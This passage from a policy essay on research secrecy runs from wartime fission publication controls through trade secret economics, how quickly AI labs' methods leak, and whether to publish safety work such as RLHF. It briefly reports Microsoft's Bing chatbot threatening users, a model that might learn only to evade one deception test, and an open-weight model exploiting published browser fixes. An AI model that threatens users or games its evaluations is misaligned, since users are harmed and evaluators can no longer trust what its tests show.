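Szilard took his worries to Columbia University, where the leading nuclear physicist was Enrico Fermi, who had just fled Fascist Italy (Physics Today, 1976). The two worked together, but according to Byers's *Fermi and Szilard* (2002), Szilard favoured secrecy and Fermi opposed it. By March, experiments at Columbia had shown that fission releases neutrons, and papers were ready for the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, wanted to withhold them. Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to accept the majority decision. Within a day or two they learned that Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had published the same finding in *Nature* on 18 March. Fermi then insisted that withholding the papers made no sense.

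Szilard's group kept trying that spring, with help from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. Leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing, but Joliot refused. Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, that Joliot apparently refused because the *Physical Review* had published a letter sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Publication continued freely for about another year. About a month after Joliot's first paper, the German scientist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to their War Office to draw its attention to the new physics.

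Fermi argued that withholding a finding is pointless if someone else will publish it, an argument that Shevlane and Dafoe reject. He was right about the finding at issue in March 1939, which someone else had already published. He was less clearly right about the results that followed, most of which no one had yet published.

The next attempt went better, partly because Europe was now at war. In February 1940, Szilard (1940) sent a manuscript to the editor of the *Physical Review* with a letter suggesting that someone consult Washington first, since the government had taken an interest in the subject. In April the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American scientific journals, and the National Research Council set one up. It had no legal power, but editors cooperated. In May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, asked Szilard whether he should withhold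 a letter on obtaining atomic energy from the common form of uranium, and Turner then withheld it.

Even under this system, the *Physical Review* published the discovery of element 93 in June 1940. Element 93 decays into plutonium, the material later used in the Nagasaki bomb. The journal held back the paper announcing plutonium itself until 1946.

### What Germany missed

The most important result the physicists withheld concerned graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Measurements at Columbia showed that pure graphite would work well. George Pegram, a senior physicist there, thought the result should stay unpublished, and Fermi agreed.

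In Germany the physicist Walther Bothe made a similar measurement and found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample contained impurities. The Germans turned to heavy water, which is rare, and could never obtain enough. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how governments could restrict AI research, quotes the classification expert Arvin Quist, who thought Germany's programme "might have been significantly different" if its scientists had seen the American result.

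This is the best evidence that the physicists' secrecy delayed anyone, but it rests on a guess about what the Germans would have done. Some historians believe that German officials knew about the impurities and chose heavy water because purifying graphite would cost too much. Germany also gave its bomb research far fewer resources than the United States did. The Germans would have learned from the American figure that graphite was worth the expense, but they would still have had to build the reactors.

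### What the silence told Georgy Flyorov

The same secrecy alerted Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that their work had become secret because it concerned a weapon, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

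The Americans had made little effort to hide that they were withholding research. TIME reported during the war that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it appeared once a month instead of twice. The silence protected the physicists' methods but revealed that they had something worth hiding. A steady supply of harmless papers by the same physicists would have made the gap harder to notice.

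It is unclear how much Flyorov's letter changed. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on British bomb research in the autumn of 1941. When Stalin's government approved a small programme in September 1942, it had the spies' reports as well as Flyorov's inference.

### The Atomic Energy Acts

After the war, Congress replaced the physicists' voluntary system with a much stricter one. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called *restricted data*, which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material to generate power. Only the new Atomic Energy Commission could release it. Such information is therefore secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen with no access to government work, and lawyers call it "born secret". Under the Invention Secrecy Act, by contrast, an official has to read a patent application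 and decide whether to make it secret.

The 1946 Act also banned patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for using it in weapons, and revoked existing ones. Inventors had to report such inventions to the Commission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 narrowed the ban to inventions useful only in atomic weapons, so that companies could patent civilian reactor technology. WIPO's *Legislative Implementation of Flexibilities*, a survey of national patent laws by the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists both the nuclear provisions and the Invention Secrecy Act as security exceptions.

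Congress let owners of revoked patents claim just compensation, and let people who reported an unpatentable weapon invention apply for an award. When setting the amounts, the Commission had to consider how novel, useful and important the invention was, and how much of the research the government had funded. In 1953 it agreed to pay $300,000 for a patent on slowing neutrons that Fermi and his Italian colleagues had filed in the 1930s.

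Unlike compensation under the Invention Secrecy Act, these awards do not require an inventor who reports a weapon invention to prove that they lost a sale because of secrecy. The government pays for the invention and is the only party authorised to read about it. Lawmakers could adapt this arrangement to dangerous AI methods.

### Spies, outsiders and uranium

The strict law came too late to protect the design of the first bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed them, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied it. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years. Soviet physicists would probably have built a bomb without it, since they were also working on their own lighter and more powerful design, which they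 tested in 1951.

Independent work also weakened secrecy inside the United States. Former Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept", according to *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Physics Today, 2012). The article also describes a group at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb and who set out in the autumn of 1945 to show how much an outsider could learn. They extrapolated from an official report into sensitive territory and prepared a textbook, which displeased the War Department.

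In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland, who had no security clearance, worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from open sources and interviews. The government obtained a court order that stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing his article, but dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material by another writer. Mark and Scher expect American courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research in the same way, presuming it unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

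A country with a leaked bomb design still needed uranium and very large plants to build a bomb. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, mostly to produce a small amount of uranium and plutonium for the bombs. The Soviet Union had the American design in 1945 but was short of uranium. It seized about 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany but did not start its first plutonium production reactor until 1948.

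The time before a rival has a working weapon is therefore the sum of two periods:

- time to capability = secrecy period + time to build

After Fuchs's report, secrecy no longer delayed the Soviet Union, but building a bomb still took about four years. During those years the United States could watch for new plants, buy up uranium ore and prepare its defences. Some AI capabilities have a similar barrier. Training a leading model takes a great many AI chips, which Mark and Scher compare to fissile material. But anyone who steals a finished model can copy it in hours and needs far fewer chips to run it. An algorithm that breaks a widely used cipher on ordinary computers needs no special materials, so others could build it almost immediately once they learned of it, and defenders can prepare only while it stays secret.

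## How long AI laboratories' secrets last

An AI laboratory that withholds a method delays others only until the secret gets out. Most of what laboratories withhold is commercial. *Trade secrets and innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) reports that when researchers ask industrial managers how they profit from inventions, the managers most often name secrecy and a head start over competitors, and rate patents far lower. Knowing which inventions firms hide for profit, and how those secrets get out, helps in estimating how long a dangerous method would stay secret.

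### Why firms keep their largest inventions secret

*Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) lists several reasons why a patent may protect an invention only weakly. Competitors can sometimes design around it, a court may declare it invalid, and damages are often modest. In one sample of 48 innovations, competitors had imitated 60% of the patented ones within four years. Infringement is also hard to detect when the invention is a process. AI training methods are processes that run inside a company's own data centres, so a patent holder might never learn that a competitor was using its method.

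Their model has a firm that has found a cheaper way to make a product, and one competitor. Only the firm knows how much cheaper the new process is. The two then act in three steps:

1. The firm decides whether to patent the process and how much of it to reveal. It can reveal everything, or only enough to bring the competitor's costs part of the way down.
2. The competitor decides whether to use what the firm has revealed. If there is a patent, the competitor risks paying damages.
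3. Both decide how much to produce. The more they produce between them, the lower the price.

A single number, g, describes the strength of the patent:

- g = chance that a court finds infringement × royalty as a share of the competitor's revenue

Revealing the process lowers the competitor's costs, but it also proves that the firm's own costs are low. The competitor therefore expects the firm to produce a lot, and cuts its own output to avoid flooding the market. The firm can't get the same effect by merely claiming that its costs are low, because a firm without the process could claim that too.

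Suppose the old process costs $60 a unit, no customer will pay more than $100, and g is 10% (say, a 50% chance of a 20% royalty). Solving the model's equations for three inventions of different sizes gives these results:

| Cost with the new process | Patent? | Cost the competitor could reach | Share of the saving revealed | Competitor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $55 | Yes | $55 | 100% | Keeps the old process |
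| $45 | Yes | $49.80 | 68% | Copies and risks damages |
| $30 | No | $51.30 | 29% | Copies what it can, free of charge |

The $5 saving is too small to be worth a lawsuit. The competitor would earn about 15% less by copying the invention than by keeping the old process, so the firm loses nothing by disclosing everything. If the firm held something back, the competitor would think the invention was even smaller than it is.

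With a $15 saving, copying is worthwhile for the competitor because it nearly doubles its profit. The firm now holds back about a third of the saving. It still takes out a patent, because the damages it expects to collect work like royalties on an unofficial licence.

A firm that has halved its costs earns so much from its own sales that damages hardly matter to it, so it gives up the patent. That choice is evidence of a large advantage, since a firm with a smaller one would want the damages. The firm can therefore reveal less than the firm with the $15 saving did. In this example, firms disclose everything if the new process costs more than about $53.70 and give up the patent if it costs less than about $34.90. The second threshold exists only when patents are weak, because every firm in the model takes out a patent once g exceeds one-third.

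Anton and Yao suggest that Ford behaved this way in 1913–15, when it let journalists write at length about its moving assembly line, which it had not patented. One series of articles became a 440-page book. The book left out much of what competitors needed to make the system work, but it showed them that Ford's costs were very low.

OpenAI's history is consistent with the model. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, recounts that the company released the code and weights of its first language model, GPT-1, and then released GPT-2 in stages. From GPT-3 onward it kept both the weights and the training procedures secret, as did much of the industry. OpenAI said it feared misuse, while some observers pointed out that the secrecy began just as the models became worth money. Either motive would have produced the same sequence, so we can't tell from it which mattered more.

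The model leaves out people outside the market who might be harmed. If AI developers follow its logic, they will hide their largest advances, including harmless ones, and publish small improvements, including dangerous ones. The model also can't predict how long a secret will last, because it assumes that the competitor does no research of its own.

### How fast industrial technology leaks

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic measurements of how quickly industrial secrets leak, based on data from 100 American firms. Competitors generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked, so the method did not stay secret noticeably longer than the fact that the project existed.

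*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to trace the spread of ideas between firms and found longer lags than Mansfield did, typically 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations record only published follow-on work, which takes extra time to appear, so Mansfield's figures are the better guide to how soon a stolen or leaked method could do harm.

### Stronger secrecy laws and staff who change jobs

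Governments have tried to slow these leaks by strengthening trade secret law, with mixed results for innovation. By 2013, 47 American states had adopted a model law called the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Contigiani and colleagues cite the economist Ivan Png, who found that larger companies in technology-intensive fields spent more on research if their state had enacted the law, as one would expect if better protection makes research more profitable.

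Their own study concerns a stricter rule, the *inevitable disclosure doctrine*, which lets a court stop someone from taking a job with a competitor if the work would inevitably draw on the old employer's secrets. The leading case involved William Redmond, who managed sports drinks at PepsiCo and accepted a job at its competitor Quaker in 1994. He had no contract forbidding the move, and he had promised Quaker not to disclose other companies' secrets. The court still kept him out of the job until May 1995, because he could hardly make decisions about Quaker's drinks without using what he knew of PepsiCo's plans.

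Contigiani and colleagues followed 353,889 inventors between 1976 and 2003 and compared those in states whose courts adopted the doctrine with those elsewhere. Adoption reduced inventors' output, measured by their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Part of the fall came from companies keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them, but output also fell where companies were unlikely to make that switch. The evidence best fits a loss of motivation, since an inventor who can't leave for a better job has less reason to show how good they are. It doesn't support the popular theory that inventors who stay put have fewer ideas to combine.

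Lengthening secrecy periods through stronger secrecy law therefore has drawbacks, and a rule that kept AI researchers in their jobs might also weaken the research that defenders need. Many AI companies are based in California, where a court rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine as early as 1944. The federal trade secret act of 2016 let states decide whether to accept the doctrine, according to *Contigiani, Barankay & Hsu on the Innovation Costs of Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine* (2018), a post on the law blog Written Description.

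### Two early AI secrets: GPT-2 and o1

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a paper describing the model's design but released only a small version, followed by larger ones in May and August. In June, a student announced that he had trained a copy of the largest version, but he then decided not to release it. In August, about six months after OpenAI's announcement, the two master's students mentioned earlier released their own copy. They first had to reconstruct the training data, a large collection of web pages that OpenAI had not published. OpenAI released its full model in November.

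Here the method was largely public, and OpenAI was withholding the model itself. The six months measure how long outsiders with modest resources took to rebuild a model from its description, which is closer to the "time to build" in the atomic bomb case than to a secrecy period.

With o1, OpenAI withheld the method too. It announced a preview on 12 September 2024. Before answering, o1 wrote out a long chain of reasoning, which users could see only in summary. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the full text. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the preview was announced, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with comparable scores, together with its weights and a paper on how it was trained. The core of DeepSeek's method was to reward the model for correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming,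 and let it develop its own way of reasoning.

DeepSeek probably had the method sooner than that, because it previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had also given competitors a useful hint by announcing that o1 learned through reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and reward, and that it did better the longer it trained and the longer it thought. Anyone already working on reasoning then knew that this approach worked on a large scale. DeepSeek didn't say in its paper how much the hint helped or when its own work began.

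The DeepSeek-R1 paper ended the secrecy period for everyone at once in January 2025 by describing a method for training reasoning models. Until then, a group that wanted to train one had to work out a method for itself or obtain one from somebody who had.

### How far open-weight models lag

No one can observe most secrets directly, so researchers measure how long open-weight models take to match closed models' scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as a given open-weight model to the day that open-weight model's weights became public.

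By this measure the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Among earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when its weights came out, and R1 was 130 days behind.

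The average lag is steadier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the research group's findings, lists it as about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026.

The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity, where misuse is a more immediate concern. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, while the leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare GLM-5.3's score with 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, released in April. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

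In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a slightly shorter lag for the previous version, GLM-5.2. It did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran it on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

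AISI regards this gap as time in which defenders who can use the best closed models should prepare, before anyone can download similar abilities without safeguards. It doesn't assume that the gap will stay the same. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February 2026 or earlier, before the large jump in ability in April with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI cautions that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will make the same jump.

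These estimates may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, which raises its score without improving it as much on other tasks.

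### The routes out of a laboratory

A lag measures how soon others catch up, but not how they do it. A developer trying to keep a secret needs to know the route, because each calls for a different defence and the law treats each differently:

| Route | What the other party obtains | What the law lets the developer do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | A method of its own, perhaps a different one | Nothing, unless the developer holds a patent |
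| Published papers | The method, as far as the paper describes it | Nothing, without a patent |
| Staff moves | Know-how, including what failed | Sue over specific secrets, but not over general skill |
| Theft or leak | The weights, code or documents themselves | Sue or seek prosecution, usually too late to recover a copy |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities, without the method | Enforce its terms of use, and perhaps claim theft of a trade secret |

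It is hard to stop secrets leaving with staff because much of what researchers know is in their heads. A New York court said in 1911 that it could not make a man who changed employers "wipe clean the slate of his memory". Former OpenAI staff, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. Knowing which experiments failed can be worth as much as knowing which one worked, since it saves a competitor the cost of repeating the failures.

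Secrets can leak much sooner than the lags above suggest. Meta announced its Llama model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers and officials. Someone put them on the open internet on 3 March, as Björkegren recounts. Meta at first tried to have the copies removed, but in July it released the next version for anyone to download. Thefts can go unnoticed for much longer, so a developer may believe that a secret has lasted longer than it has. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI systems, starting in May 2022.

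### Distillation and the law

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek did this with its own model, R1, in January 2025. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1's help, to train six smaller models that other companies had released. The smaller models became much better at reasoning, although DeepSeek had not put them through the trial-and-error training that produced R1.

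The copier learns from the original model's behaviour without seeing its weights or training method. A distilled model usually can't do everything the original can, and the copier still doesn't know how to improve the original. Distillation works best when the answers include the model's full reasoning, so a developer that shows users only a summary of it, as OpenAI did with o1, makes copying harder without withholding the product.

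American trade secret law expressly allows reverse engineering, and a company that sells answers to the public can hardly claim that each answer is a secret. Copyright offers little help, since the US Copyright Office does not register material that an AI system produced without human authorship. Developers therefore rely mainly on their terms of use, which commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. If a customer breaks the terms and publishes the distilled model, the developer can sue the customer but has no contract with the people who download the model.

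Developers can argue that large-scale distillation is more than reverse engineering. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a company's public website. A federal appeals court held that this could be an improper way of acquiring the database behind the quotes, even though each quote was public. A developer could compare its model to that database, especially if the copier had used false accounts to get around usage limits. The copier would reply that it had obtained only answers and had worked out the rest by training its own model.

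### What a general lag can show about one secret

A laboratory's training technique may stay secret for years after a competitor matches its model, because two models can reach the same score by different methods. The lag of six or seven months in cybersecurity is therefore more informative about misuse, which depends on what a model can do, than about how long the laboratory's secrets last. Once an open-weight model is as good at finding software flaws as the closed model that found a particular one, anybody can use it to search the same program.

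The lag's start and end dates also differ from those of a secrecy period. The lag starts when a closed model goes on sale, although the developer may have had the ability for months already, as Raschka acknowledges. It ends when somebody publishes an equally good model, although a competitor may have had one privately long before. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Neither company had a measurable lead over the other in overall cyber ability, though both were more than half a year ahead of any model the public could download.

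How long individual secrets last also varies far more than the averages do. Suppose secrets about software flaws lasted six and a half months on average and ended at a constant rate, as in the formula from the first section. About 14% would be out within a month, and about 16% would last more than a year. A hospital that needed six months to replace its equipment would have a 40% chance of finishing before the secret got out. The same average implies a rate of about 1.85 a year, nearly twice the 0.95 that Commey assumed for sophisticated attackers looking for a substitute model. At the higher rate, 84% of those attackers would have a substitute within a year, compared with 61% in his baseline.

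A specific flaw can become public much faster than the general lag suggests, because its owner has to reveal something to fix it. A report listed by Epoch AI in October 2026 tested this with Firefox, a web browser whose developers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. It was six or seven months behind the best closed models, but it didn't have to find the flaws because the published fixes showed where they were.

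## Publishing or withholding safety methods

One drawback of publishing a method that makes AI models behave better is that it can help competitors and speed up the whole industry, because a better-behaved model is usually a better product. The best-known case is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which safety researchers developed and published, and which later became a standard step in building commercial chatbots.

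### How RLHF works

A language model that has only learned to continue text may answer a question with more questions, or with an insult, because the internet is full of both. RLHF corrects this in three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people choose the better answer in each pair.
2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices.
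3. They adjust the first model by trial and error until its answers score higher.

The scores usually follow this formula:

- chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1/(1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If answer A scores one point higher than the other answer, people would choose A about 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, 95%. Nobody has to define a good answer, as long as people can recognise one. But the model learns to give the answers its judges prefer, and they may prefer a convincing falsehood.

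Paul Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the prototype of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017. They used about 900 human judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, and people preferred the answers of a small RLHF-trained version to those of the original, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way, that November, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

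### The dispute over RLHF

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his decision to work on RLHF. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* notes that he called it a "basic solution" meant to free researchers for harder problems. He also thought the work had done little to speed up the industry, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF before long.

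One reader objected that if others would have done the work anyway, its safety benefit must be close to zero too. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", which is a fair answer, but the same reasoning applies equally to the harm.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared, was its main critic. In the comments, he estimated that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, with an effect equal to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, then accepted it as an increase of 2–5% in a very broadly defined total.

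Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT had sped up AI development. Christiano guessed that without it, AI able to match people at most tasks would arrive one to four weeks later, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. If RLHF accounted for half the effect, it sped up that arrival by four to eight weeks on Habryka's figures and by no more than two on Christiano's.

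There was little evidence for either view. Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF, and said the second was only modestly better. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in February 2023. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, a company might need RLHF to sell a chatbot at all. Another participant thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to use.

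The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues more broadly that research meant to prevent catastrophe has turned into "building a product that people will pay for".

Much of this dispute is about whether anyone should have developed RLHF, not whether they should have published it. OpenAI could have built ChatGPT even if the 2017 paper had never appeared, because it already had the method. Publication made the method available to everyone else, but they were slow to use it. DeepMind, whose researchers had helped write the paper, presented a chatbot trained with human feedback only in September 2022. Habryka himself observed that few companies had built their own RLHF systems before ChatGPT. By showing how valuable the method was, ChatGPT probably did more to spread it than the paper had in more than five years.

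### Why companies underfund safety research, and hide some of it

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) names spillovers and high upfront costs as reasons AI developers do too little safety research. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, suggests that a single insurer covering several developers could correct these problems. The insurer would have a reason to fund research that all of them could use, since it would pay for all their accidents.

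An invented example shows why some safety research never happens and some stays secret. Suppose a safety method costs $50 million to develop and five companies could use it. Each company that uses it avoids $20 million in losses and saves the public another $20 million. A version that also improves the product lets its owner take $60 million of profit from competitors, but only while they lack it. The table leaves out customers' gains from a better product.

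| | Customers don't notice the method | The method also improves the product |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's return if it publishes | −$30 million | −$30 million |
| Developer's return if it keeps the method secret | −$30 million | +$30 million |
| Net benefit to society if all five use it | $150 million | $150 million |
| Net benefit to society if only the developer uses it | −$10 million | −$10 million |

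No company will develop the method that customers don't notice, although society would gain $150 million from it. A subsidy of slightly more than $30 million would get it developed, and the developer would then have no commercial reason to hide the result. A company will develop the product-improving method without help, but will keep it secret. A government would have to offer the company more than the $60 million it would give up by publishing. A research subsidy for this method would achieve nothing unless it required publication.

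Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had little commercial value when its inventors published it in 2017, but over time it became more of a method for improving products. In March 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the training method, citing competition as well as safety.

### Reasons for holding safety work back

*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former laboratory staff, lists possible motives for withholding safety research. A company may want customers to see it as the only safe choice, or hope to comply with future rules before its competitors can. It may have found a safeguard that is too expensive to use, and expect criticism if outsiders learn of it. It may also worry that describing a danger without a solution would look bad.

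The essay presents these motives as speculation and suggests that more ordinary explanations probably account for most unpublished work. Writing a good paper takes time, and many improvements are small pieces of engineering. Some secrecy also serves the public. A description of how to bypass a model's safeguards helps criminals, and future models may learn to misbehave from published accounts of misbehaviour.

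The essay also cites a 2025 interview study that found self-driving car companies treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. If AI companies do the same, several teams will spend money solving the same problem, and some will release models without a safeguard that a competitor already has.

### Publication rules since 2025

The best-documented change is at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Those papers described the design behind today's language models.

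The stricter rules affected safety research, though the embargo was not specifically about it. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

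Stricter rules may also have encouraged researchers to leave. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the data company Zeki showing that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only two by the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the latest year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Staff also blamed better pay elsewhere and low morale, so the figures don't show how much the publication rules mattered. But if an embargo drives researchers to competitors, it could shorten the period of secrecy it was meant to protect.

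Companies have also been late with routine safety documents. Fortune (2025) found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document describing a model's tests and known risks. OpenAI had published the equivalent document for Deep Research weeks after releasing the system. In November 2026 DeepMind employees protested against contracts that ban them for life from criticising the company. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed new hires' contracts, but researchers want it to change older contracts too.

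Accounts differ on how much of its safety work OpenAI publishes. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, who wrote in July 2025 that most of it goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company publishes most of its work on extreme risks, while Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to publishing such work. French-Owen was mainly describing practical work on problems such as abuse and self-harm, so he and Gao may both be right.

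According to one essay, a senior Anthropic researcher said that staff are generally very free to publish. Anthropic had a stricter rule for work that makes models more capable. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, reports that the company said in 2023 that it rarely published such work, to avoid speeding up AI progress. Outsiders cannot count what any laboratory withholds, so these accounts don't show which one withholds the most.

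### A graded disclosure scheme

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure for deciding what to withhold. It has four levels:

| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| Public | Code, results, the evaluation procedure and any data they can legally share |
| Public with redactions | The same material without dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details |
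| Controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who agree to conditions |
| Delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for the delay now, and the material itself later |

A committee of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert decides on each restriction. It must record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether redaction or limited access would reduce it, which level applies, and when to reconsider. If any answer is missing, the committee should refuse the restriction. Its members sign a public log listing the kinds of material withheld, and anyone can challenge the decision.

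Researchers have not yet tested this procedure in practice. Navaie tried a related scoring system on eight influential papers, including four on RLHF, which scored an average of 0.75 out of 2 for transparency. In a separate pilot, none of ten safety papers cited an independent check of its main claim. Full publication therefore allows others to check a method but does not ensure that they will. Navaie also expects a laboratory to fall behind competitors if it is the only one to adopt the code, and wants conferences, funders and regulators to require the code.

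### Two tests of the scheme

Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that cuts a model's rate of deceptive answers from 8% to 2%. The committee would struggle to describe a serious misuse. Someone might reverse the training to make a model lie more, but criminals can already tell models to lie. The laboratory should therefore publish the method. It could restrict access to the test questions so that other developers don't train their models on the answers.

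Outsiders also need the details because the method may not work as it seems to. The model might have learned only to avoid detection by this particular test, and competitors who copied the method would then make the same mistake. For a claim like this, Navaie would require an independent team to repeat the work or try to break the result.

The laboratory may still refuse to publish, because customers will pay more for an honest model. Navaie intends the levels to cover commercial secrets as well as dangerous information, but the committee's questions are about misuse. The committee therefore has no basis for approving a purely commercial restriction, and no way to compensate a company that publishes.

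Reviewers using the same questions would probably have approved RLHF for publication in 2017. Habryka complained that the method sped up the whole industry, including companies with no harmful intentions, and reviewers can easily miss that kind of effect when filling out a form about who might misuse a result.

Suppose testers find a way to raise a model's success at a dangerous biological task from 5% to 60% with a little extra training. Other developers need to know, because their own tests may also understate what their models can do. But anyone with a similar open-weight model could use the technique immediately. The testers should give it to developers and government evaluators under controlled access, and tell the public only that existing tests can underestimate this kind of ability. They should also keep the 60% figure private, because attackers who saw it would know the technique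 is worth looking for.

Sharing makes a leak more likely. Suppose outsiders would find the technique at a total rate of one a year, and each organisation told about it leaks at a rate of 0.05 a year. By the formula from the first section, if no organisation is told, the secret has a 78% chance of lasting the three months that developers need to improve their safeguards. Telling ten organisations lowers the chance to 69%. That reduction is small enough to accept if the ten could not otherwise start work.

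Under the scheme, a promise to publish once every model is safe might never take effect, because nobody can repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It would be more realistic to publish once freely available models can do the task without the technique. The public log could also give attackers a hint, much as the physicists' silence did for Flyorov. It would reveal less if it listed only broad categories and was updated in batches every few months.

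### When to publish, share narrowly or delay

Wasil and colleagues point out that a laboratory can publish later but can never take a publication back. This is a good reason to share a result with a small audience first when it might help attackers. It is a weaker reason to withhold a protective method, because competitors may release less safe models during the delay, and the harm from those models can be just as permanent.

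A laboratory should publish a safety result in full when many developers need to use or check it and publication would add little to what attackers can already do. Losing a commercial lead can justify compensating the laboratory, but it doesn't make the result dangerous. How publication might affect the pace of the industry should be estimated separately, though the RLHF dispute shows how uncertain that estimate would be.

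Narrow sharing makes sense when a stranger could quickly turn the result into an attack and the organisations able to respond are few and known. At least one recipient should have no commercial interest in the result, because a company may find it embarrassing as well as dangerous.
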